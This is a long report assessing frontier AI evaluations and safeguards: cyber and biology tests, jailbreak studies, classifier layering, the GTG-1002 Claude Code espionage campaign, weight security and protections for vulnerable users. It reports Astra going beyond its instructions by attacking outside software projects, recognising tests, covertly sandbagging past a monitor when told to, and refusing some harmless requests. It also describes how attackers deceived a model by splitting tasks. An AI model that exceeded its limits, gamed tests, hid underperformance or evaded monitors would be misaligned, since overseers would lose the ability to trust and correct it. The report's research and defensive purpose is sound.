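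The most direct evidence came from attacks on real software. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating-system kernel, along with common research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts could supervise for safety and check results but not suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that the copy Astra had attacked lacked some of the normal protections, so they told it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra took less than 12 hours to find a flaw in the kernel and use it to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

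OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, as saying that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems".

An outside test gives some reason to doubt the word "many". In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports testing the model against current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and a modern phone. But it solved none of the challenges in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. When Astra broke into a browser, the browser's sandbox was switched off, so the same attack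 would not have taken over an ordinary user's computer.

The two sets of results could differ because of the targets, the amount of computing used or the meaning of "hardened". Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI withholds the names of its targets while their makers may still be fixing the flaws. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it means the public evidence covers only one browser and one operating system. Those two cases make the Critical rating plausible but don't show success against many systems. OpenAI was still right to choose the higher rating, because wrongly calling Astra safe would have done much more harm than wrongly calling it dangerous.

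Irregular's results also show how hard it is to grade a test's difficulty. Irregular sorted the challenges by how hard it expected them to be, but Astra solved 39% of the Hard ones and 30% of the Medium ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was 14% on Easy challenges and 17% on Hard ones. A company that relied on such grades could wrongly conclude that a model that failed "easy" tasks couldn't do harder ones.

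### A simulated attack on a company network

In a real intrusion, an attacker must move from machine to machine as well as break into a program. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones" to measure whether models can do this. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps. Operations of this kind would take experts hours, days or weeks.

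The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. With a budget of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), they averaged about 22 steps. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before.

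Ten attempts are too few to rank the models reliably. If Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally capable, a gap at least as large as that between six and three successes would still occur about 37% of the time. For judging danger, the ranking is less important than the fact that both models succeeded at all. An attacker whose chance of success is 30% on each independent attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five:

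1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

This calculation assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences. That is true in the simulation, because AISI's networks have no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm. But a well-run company might detect the first clumsy attempt and block any more. The results are therefore better evidence about poorly defended organisations, of which there are many, than about the hardened targets in OpenAI's Critical threshold. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's caution that the evidence doesn't establish when AI will reach specific capability thresholds.

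The simulation can also understate the danger. The Decoder reports that models did better the more tokens they could use, and that even the best models' performance hadn't levelled off. A success rate measured at one token budget is therefore a poor guide to what a wealthy attacker could achieve. Such an attacker could also pair the model with a human expert, while the test measures the model working alone.

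### What a laboratory trial found

The biology tests in the table above measure what a model knows, but only a trial with people can measure how much it helps them. In a trial between June and August 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models or with the internet alone (*Measuring mid-2025 LLM-assistance on novice performance in biology*, 2026). The participants carried out laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic material.

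The AI group did no better on the main measure. About four of its members (5.2%) completed the workflow, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet group. With so few successes, the trial could not measure the size of any effect precisely. A rough 95% interval calculated from those counts runs from a 78% reduction in the chance of success to almost a threefold increase. The researchers also pooled the individual tasks, on which more people succeeded, and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have slightly hindered the novices or more than doubled their chances of success.

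Detecting a doubling on the main measure would have taken a much larger trial. Suppose the true success rates were p₁ = 6.6% without AI and p₂ = 13.2% with it. To have an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual level of significance, each group would need about

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² ≈ 320 people

That makes about 640 in total, more than four times as many as took part.

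The trial is still the best reason to be sceptical of written tests. In it, models that do well on biology questions gave novices at most modest help in the laboratory, so a high score isn't enough to conclude that a model is dangerous. But the trial tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones can do more of the work themselves. In a test that OpenAI reports, SecureBio had models reproduce specialised biological AI systems from published papers. A helpful-only version of Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. People have also had another year to learn how to use AI well. It is not yet known whether these improvements help novices in the laboratory.

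The companies could answer this question but mostly haven't tried. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies and evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that none had run a human uplift trial on the flagship models under review. OpenAI cites earlier laboratory studies in its Astra assessment and says further ones might change its conclusion. Slow results are an obstacle. Hong and colleagues published about six months after their trial ended, and companies had released newer models by then. A company could reduce the delay by keeping a trial running and assigning each new group of participants to its latest model.

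### When the tests become too easy

Trials are too slow for the pace of AI development, and automated tests become too easy as models improve. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, but Mythos Preview later succeeded on 73% of them. OpenAI has retired both of the automated tests it used to identify High cyber capability because its models had reached the top of the scale.

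METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has run into this limit with its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the probability of completing a task of length t is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β describes how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Suppose that β is 1 and that the longest tasks in the set take 16 hours. A model with a horizon of 16 hours would complete half of them, one with a horizon of 32 hours two-thirds, and one with a horizon of 64 hours four-fifths. If there were only five such tasks, a single lucky success could make the difference between very different estimates.

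METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its result for an early version of Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", which is a useful warning about how much the model can do but doesn't set an upper limit.

A test that has become too easy can still support a decision to apply safeguards, but it can't show that a model is below the next threshold. Writing harder tests takes time, and each replacement makes it more difficult to compare new models with old ones.

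### How to score a model that cheats

Test results also depend on what counts as a success. On ExploitBench, Astra got full credit for the task where it had switched to a flaw it remembered. On ExploitGym, another test that OpenAI used, it would have scored zero for doing the same, because a model gets credit only if a judge confirms that it exploited the intended flaw.

Both rules are defensible. An attacker can use any flaw that works, so the generous rule better reflects the practical danger to the software in the test. But it also gives a model credit for remembering old flaws, which are useless against an updated system. The strict rule measures skill better, although a model that finds an unexpected way in may be more dangerous than one that follows the intended route.

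Unintended clues cause similar problems. In one biology test, models had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some versions of Astra inferred that exactly one would, because the name of a setting in the test environment included "single_true". OpenAI found the leak only by reading what the models had done, and has since retired the test. Astra scored 0% on it anyway, so the clue didn't inflate the final result. Publishing a score under both strict and generous rules, along with the number of disputed successes, would let outsiders judge how much the scoring had affected the result.

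### Models that recognise a test

A model can also detect that it is being tested. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and examined its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before acting. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its own scenarios, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found rates of 41.1% for Astra at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

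This seriously weakens tests of behaviour, because a model might act well only when it thinks someone is watching. OpenAI checked for this by comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol only on tasks where neither model had mentioned a test. Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but the check catches only suspicions that a model writes down, and Astra is much better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes.

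Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In a simulated hacking exercise whose rules didn't mention the internet, AISI found that Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated. The result is less alarming if Astra attacks only when it has correctly identified its environment as simulated. But AISI adds that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

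Capability tests are more robust, but only when the model succeeds, because it can't fake a working attack on a browser. A model can still fail on purpose, which OpenAI lists among its research categories as sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told Astra to hide this, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging.

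Astra did this because it was told to, which is very different from doing it unprompted. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, says there is strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warns in the same article that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that don't believe they are being watched. The two views are compatible, since Selsam is describing a trend rather than current models.

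For now, OpenAI's finding that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity is better supported than its findings that the model is below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement. The cybersecurity finding is based on attacks that worked, while the other two are based largely on low test scores and hold only if Astra did not deliberately underperform.

### Tests that finish too late

Outside evaluators could catch some of these mistakes, but they often get very little time. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and got four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Apollo had three days. According to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before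 a public release.

Short tests make evaluators more likely to miss an ability. Astra needed 29 hours for its first successful attack on the browser. OpenAI's experts then had to establish that the copy of the browser lacked some protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack. An evaluator with three or four days has little time for such a correction. Haste is especially hard to reconcile with "cannot rule out" reasoning, because evaluators must seriously try to find a danger before anyone concludes that it is absent.

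External tests can also come too late to cover internal deployment. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Such tests can still inform the decision to release a model, but by then the model may already have caused harm inside the company. OpenAI was the only company to disclose the timing of external testing relative to internal use, so the others may do no better. For Astra, OpenAI introduced its own alignment tests, which the model had to pass before wider use inside the company. This closes part of the gap, but it leaves the earliest deployment decision to the company's own evaluators.

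## Safeguards against deliberate misuse

A company that finds a dangerous ability in a model, or can't rule one out, usually still wants to sell access to the model. It then has to keep the ability from the few people who would abuse it without making the model much less useful to everyone else. Companies use a strategy called defence in depth, which layers several safeguards so that an attack that gets past one may still fail at the next.

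### A harmful request, layer by layer

Suppose someone asks a closed model, which runs only on servers that its developer controls, for help growing a dangerous virus. The first safeguard is to filter the training data. Developers can use keyword filters and classifiers to remove documents about weapons, so that the model never learns the answer. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, notes that a model can still piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless texts, and that a user can supply the missing information in the conversation. Pathogen research also helps people make vaccines, and security knowledge helps them defend computers, so removing all of it would make a model much less useful to scientists and defenders.

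If the model does know the answer, refusal training should stop it from helping. OpenAI measures this layer with the other safeguards switched off. Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biology requests in these tests, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it refused 2.2% of harmless requests, twice its predecessor's rate.

Jailbreaks are a harder test. OpenAI used attack programs to write prompts that would get past its earlier models' refusals. Astra refused 97.3% of the prompts about high-risk biology and 91.5% of those about hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and 59%. The gap exaggerates the progress, because the prompts targeted older models' weak points. But half the prompts came from an attack program that OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra, so Astra wasn't just recognising attacks from its training.

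The next safeguard is a layer of classifiers. In OpenAI's system, a fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model decides whether the answer belongs to a prohibited category and blocks it if so. For higher-risk uses, additional classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes and pause the answer if it seems about to become harmful. This layer can be stricter than the model's own refusals. For example, it restricts help with troubleshooting experiments on respiratory viruses, which a legitimate virologist may well need.

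SecureBio tested these layers together. Astra answered 17.1% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, down from 33.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. SecureBio had noted when testing GPT-5.6 Sol that the answers it counts as failures vary greatly in risk, so 17.1% is not the share of requests that led to real danger.

A project can be dangerous even if each conversation looks harmless, so companies also monitor accounts. When an account shows enough warning signs, OpenAI reviews it automatically and sometimes manually. The company can then make the model more cautious for that user, restrict access to some abilities, or ban the account. OpenAI admits that this approach is imprecise. A security researcher who repeatedly tests attacks on a client's software can produce much the same pattern of activity as a criminal. A criminal can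 also open another account after being banned.

Access programmes for vetted professionals are meant to reduce how much these safeguards obstruct legitimate work. One of OpenAI's is Daybreak Blue, for people who defend computer systems. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit (a working demonstration that someone could abuse a flaw) with standard access, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Defenders outside the programme may find a flaw but can rarely use Astra to prove that it can be exploited. OpenAI said before the release that its safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intended.

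Vetting also makes some accounts much more valuable to thieves. OpenAI therefore requires individual members to turn on stronger account security and keeps the highest-risk requests off limits even for them. Analyst firm Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that Anthropic and Google also keep their most cyber-capable configurations behind separate access tiers.

### What several layers add up to

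*Illustration 1: three layers.* Suppose that a request must pass three safeguards and that each misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share of attacks that gets through is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If the same trick defeats all three, the second and third layers add nothing, and 10% get through. Reality probably lies somewhere between. Suppose the failures are independent for nine attacks in ten and shared for the tenth:

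0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% ≈ 1.1%

A small amount of overlap thus makes the system eleven times leakier than simple multiplication suggests.

Companies know this and try to make their safeguards fail in different ways. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. The best public evidence that such differences help comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which compared two ordinary classifiers, which are separate language models, with a probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's internal activity. The probe's scores correlated less with an ordinary classifier's than the two ordinary classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with an ordinary classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two ordinary classifiers, although the probe needs almost no computation.

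Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 700 attempts. If the chance is 10%, seven attempts are enough. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) surveyed results that developers had reported by mid-2025 and found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten tries. Account bans matter because they limit the number of attempts, even though they don't block individual requests.

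*Illustration 2: the rare attacker.* Suppose a company receives a billion requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest:

true flags: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950

false flags: 0.001 × 999,999,000 ≈ 1,000,000

Fewer than one in a thousand of the classifier's flags are correct. A company that banned everyone flagged would ban users for about a million harmless requests to stop 950 harmful ones, and it could never have people read all the flagged requests.

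A second classifier that checks only what the first one flagged helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes. With the same error rates as the first, it would confirm about 900 of the true flags and only about 1,000 of the false ones, so nearly half of the remaining flags would be correct. But if the same innocent questions about virology confuse both classifiers, most of the false flags remain, so overlapping failures hurt legitimate users as well as letting attackers through.

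### Anthropic's classifier tests

Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of this layer. Its classifiers guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Engineers train them on artificial examples that follow a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not discuss. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests. An updated version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version also required 23.7% more computation, and that participants in a public contest found one universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across many harmful requests.

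The 2025 system checked questions and answers separately, which left it open to attacks in which each looked harmless on its own. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with classifiers that check each answer together with the question. They then paid testers to find one strategy that would produce detailed answers to all eight of a set of questions about weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it contained at least half as many of the important points as an unguarded model's answer. A strategy that succeeded on more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

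| Classifier system | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Added computing cost (older system = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, separate checks | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Joint check of question and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap check first, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
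| Final version, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. No tester found a strategy that worked on all eight questions.

The reduction in cost is large and convincing. The evidence for greater robustness is thinner, because one vulnerability is a very small number. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities. The chance of seeing no more than one would then have been

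e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12

Even if the final version were no more robust than the older one, a result this good would occur about 12% of the time. The size of the fall in refusals also depends on which figure is used for the older system. The paper compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but its own version of the older system had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

A contest also tests a system only against the people who enter. Participants had found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system in the table's third row, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the contest found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final version might have similar weaknesses that nobody in the contest was skilled enough to find.

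Attacks that get past the classifiers can also make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly. Under two types of attack that had defeated the older classifiers, its score fell to 32.3% and 49%. Someone who relied on such answers to make a weapon would get many wrong ones. But the drop differed a lot between the two attacks, and a better attack might avoid most of it.

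### What outside experts could break

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, states that the institute's testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of similar models without safeguards.

Bypassing safeguards had come to require more effort. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that got one leading system to answer prohibited biology questions. An expert testing another leading system, released six months later, needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack. The institute expects a novice would take far longer.

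This was real progress, but it was narrow. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by the head of the UK AI Security Institute's attack team, puts the time needed to find a jailbreak at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A company can be strict about pathogens because few people have an innocent reason to ask for certain details. Hacking is harder to police because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. More capable models aren't automatically better protected. Across the models in one public competition, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that most of the difference comes from how much effort a company puts into its defences.

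Results from 2026 fit this pattern. The Decoder reports that the institute needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes what appears to be the same test and notes that the team shares the problems it finds with the companies. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked. According to Penligent, a security vendor citing the GPT-5.6 system card, the institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to that model's launch. Some took only hours, though the testers knew much more about the safeguards than a customer would.

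Astra did better, at least in the tests that OpenAI has described. Four private organisations looked for jailbreaks, with feedback on which layer of safeguards had blocked their attempts, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company says it has added countermeasures. Those searches had an advantage over real attackers because they had access to the model's private reasoning and the text of its safeguard policies.

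Needing six or seven hours to find a jailbreak would hardly deter a criminal group, let alone an intelligence agency. It is a bigger obstacle for an isolated person with little skill, the kind of attacker the High biological threshold mainly concerns. But someone who copies a published jailbreak needs almost none of that time. How quickly a company notices and blocks a new jailbreak may therefore matter as much as how long an expert took to find it. Companies publish much less about how quickly they respond.

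Attackers can also choose the model that is easiest to jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares four models under the same automated attacks. It estimates what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For xAI's Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 to cover every domain and $24 for hacking alone. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

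GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's toolkit, although government experts repeatedly broke the safeguards of the model family it belongs to. These results are compatible because the toolkit recombines known techniques, some of which anyone could find online within about fifteen minutes, while the experts could invent new ones and see more of how the safeguards worked. FAR.AI describes its test as a floor and warns that a model that passes isn't necessarily secure.

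The gap between the models suggests that much of the remaining weakness results from companies' choices. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that defences already exist for every weakness it found, and that other companies were using them. Strong safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI do limited good if someone they block can spend $58 on a competitor's model instead. The safeguards still keep that person away from the most capable systems, so their benefit depends on how much more those systems can do than the competitor's.

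### A campaign that got past the safeguards

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

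Anthropic trains its model to refuse such work, but the attackers deceived it about who they were and split the operation into tasks that seemed routine on their own. This defeated the safeguards that assess one request at a time. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign through account monitoring, which can connect many requests. It noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, investigated for about ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities.

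The case supports both sides of the argument about current safeguards. Defenders can say that layering worked, because monitoring caught the attackers after refusals failed, and most of the intended victims escaped. Claude's errors also hindered the attackers, since the passwords it reported obtaining sometimes didn't work. Critics can answer that monitoring succeeded only after the attackers had broken into real organisations. Stopping espionage late still limits the damage, but someone seeking a biological weapon might get the dangerous information in the first few answers, and banning the account afterwards wouldn't take it back.

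Security researchers also complained that Anthropic hadn't published the technical traces that would let others check its account or look for the same attackers. Companies have reasons to withhold some of this information, such as protecting victims and investigations. But withholding it leaves outsiders relying on the company for both the facts and the assessment of its own safeguards.

The 2026 threat reports also include misuse that no company could have fully caught by monitoring its own customers, such as the partly local operation Google described after finding the attacker's server.

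### Why threat reports can't show what was missed

A threat report counts the campaigns that a company detected. The number of detections, D, depends on the number of campaigns, N, and the share that the company catches, s:

D = N × s

If a company detects fifty misuse campaigns, it could have found half of 100 or a twentieth of 1,000. If the number doubles the next year, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have become twice as good at finding it. The most worrying campaigns are also the least likely to be counted, since careful attackers leave fewer signs.

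A second, independent source would make it possible to estimate the total. Ecologists do this when they count fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose a company finds 40 campaigns that abused its model. Police and security firms, working from victims' computers, find 30 that abused the same model, of which 10 are also on the company's list. The estimated total is

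N ≈ 40 × 30 / 10 = 120

and the company caught about a third of them. These numbers are invented. The method also assumes that the two searches are independent, whereas clumsy attackers are easier for everyone to find, which would make the true total higher than the estimate. Even so, a rough estimate would say more about adequacy than another list of banned accounts. AI companies, police and security firms already hold much of the information, though investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

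### Open-weight models

Safeguards added after training do little to prevent misuse if someone can download the model. According to the UK AI Security Institute, basic techniques can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals, and the developer can't fix weaknesses discovered later. Davies says open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

Developers have tried to make dangerous knowledge harder to recover from models. One method, unlearning, suppresses knowledge after training. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which researchers reversed it by training the model further on fewer than 100 examples. Filtering the training data looks more promising, because the model never learns the material. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering worked well and selectively in open models that handle proteins, but that a determined user might be able to undo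 it with further training.

Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators had already become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. But open release also has considerable benefits. It lets independent researchers study models closely and reproduce each other's results, and companies that sell closed models often adopt safety techniques developed on open ones.

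For now, the main protection is that open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones. AISI found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI and its American counterpart also found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, trailed the leading US closed models.

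A delay of months is useful if software makers use it to fix flaws and organisations such as hospitals install the fixes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this an adaptation buffer, a period in which defenders know about a dangerous ability but most attackers can't yet use it. If the four-to-seven-month gap applied to Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, open-weight models with similar hacking ability would appear between January and April 2027. This is only an extrapolation, because AISI measured the gap on earlier models and Astra was a large step up. But it suggests how short the delay from a closed model's safeguards may be. Many organisations take longer than that to replace old software, and a few months might not be enough to build up stocks of vaccines or protective equipment against biological weapons.

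### Stolen model weights

Theft of a model's parameters, also called weights, removes even that delay. It could do more harm than an open release, because the stolen model might be the most capable in existence. A thief who took one of the helpful-only versions that companies keep for testing wouldn't need a jailbreak.

In 2024, the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, based on which attackers a company could keep out. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 2 stops typical professional hackers, and level 3 stops organised criminal groups and many insiders. Level 4 should withstand most operations by leading state agencies, and level 5 should withstand their top-priority operations. RAND thought companies would probably need government help to reach level 5.

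The companies only partly disclose how secure their models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated a security standard that aimed to stop most attackers other than states. The standard explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and the most sophisticated attackers, such as state programmes that target the company specifically. Google DeepMind's framework has recommended a RAND level for each of its capability thresholds, but these recommendations don't show which level the company has reached. OpenAI's system card for Astra mentions access controls, monitoring, programmes against insider threats, and encryption of the model's saved copies, but it doesn't name a security level or the kinds of attackers these measures should keep out.

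One of the more concrete measures is to limit how fast data can leave the servers. Frontier models are very large, so a slow connection gives a company time to notice a theft. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, which makes one terabyte in total. At a gigabyte per second, a thief could copy it in about 17 minutes. At a megabyte per second, the same theft would take

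10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

This works only if every route out of the building has such a limit, including the pockets of people with access to the drives.

Some secrecy about security is sensible, because a detailed description would help attackers. A company could still have an outside firm test its defences and publish the security level they met, without revealing how they work. Until companies do this, outsiders cannot tell whether the most capable models are safe only from ordinary criminals or also from the intelligence agency that Anthropic suspects of sponsoring GTG-1002.

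## Protecting ordinary users from harm

Safeguards against misuse treat the user as a possible threat, but a chatbot can also harm someone who only wants advice, company or help with homework. Refusing forbidden requests does little to prevent this, because the harm often develops over many exchanges that each look harmless.

### How ordinary conversations go wrong

Some of the danger comes from flattery. Post-training rewards answers that people like, and people tend to like answers that agree with them, as in the experiment described by Stanford's AI100 panel. The harm is usually minor, such as too much praise for a mediocre poem. But if a user believes that aircraft are putting thoughts into his head, an agreeable answer can confirm his delusion. Each answer also depends on the conversation so far, so earlier agreement makes further agreement more likely.

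Long conversations are riskier than short ones. Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that assesses technology for children, found that chatbots often responded well to clear mental health prompts in brief exchanges but much worse in long conversations like those teenagers actually have. Even a model that didn't get worse would eventually make a mistake. If each answer has an independent 99% chance of being appropriate, the chance that 100 answers in a row are all appropriate is

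0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Nearly two in three such conversations would contain at least one bad answer.

A user can become emotionally dependent on a chatbot even if none of its answers is bad on its own. The chatbot is always available and never gets tired or hurt, so an isolated person may find it easier to turn to than a friend.

A chatbot's medical advice can be dangerous even when the general facts are right, because the chatbot can't examine users and has only what they type to go on. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI after her death, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive.

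Sexual content can reach children whenever a company doesn't know their age. Sexual images of real people can harm victims who have never used the product, so protections that detect distress in a user's messages can't help them.

### What the protections detect

Companies combine several protections, which depend on different signals.

| Protection | What it detects | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
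| Training for crisis conversations | Signs of suicidal thoughts, psychosis, mania or unhealthy attachment | The signs may be indirect, or the model may respond worse late in a long conversation |
| Routing to a safer model | Sensitive conversations that began with another model | A conversation that the system doesn't recognise as sensitive stays where it is |
| Helpline prompts | Signs of a crisis | The prompt may not appear, or users may see it so often that they stop reading it |
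| Age estimation | Stated age, age of the account, topics and times of use | A child who registers as an adult may keep the adult version |
| Parental alerts | Signs of suicide, self-harm, violence or an eating disorder in a linked teenager's account | Parents without a linked account receive nothing, and alerts can arrive late |
| Image filters | Forbidden requests, nudity or people who look under age | A filter for nudity can miss a degrading picture in a bikini, and an image doesn't reveal whether its subject consented |

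OpenAI staff review all flagged content before alerting a parent and aim to do so within an hour, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Review delays alerts but can prevent false alarms, which matters because an alert could put a teenager with an abusive parent in more danger.

Adult ChatGPT users can choose a contact for OpenAI to notify if it has serious concerns about self-harm. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT adds mental health safety feature* (2026) describes this as optional. Users have to set it up in advance, and the most isolated may have nobody to name.

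### OpenAI's own figures

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 clinicians. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of distress and how much the update improved the model's answers. The figures below come only from OpenAI.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
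|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired answers in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Desired answers in more than 1,000 hard test conversations, before and after | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |
| Fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, as clinicians rated them | 39% (n = 677) | 52% (n = 630) | 42% (n = 507) |

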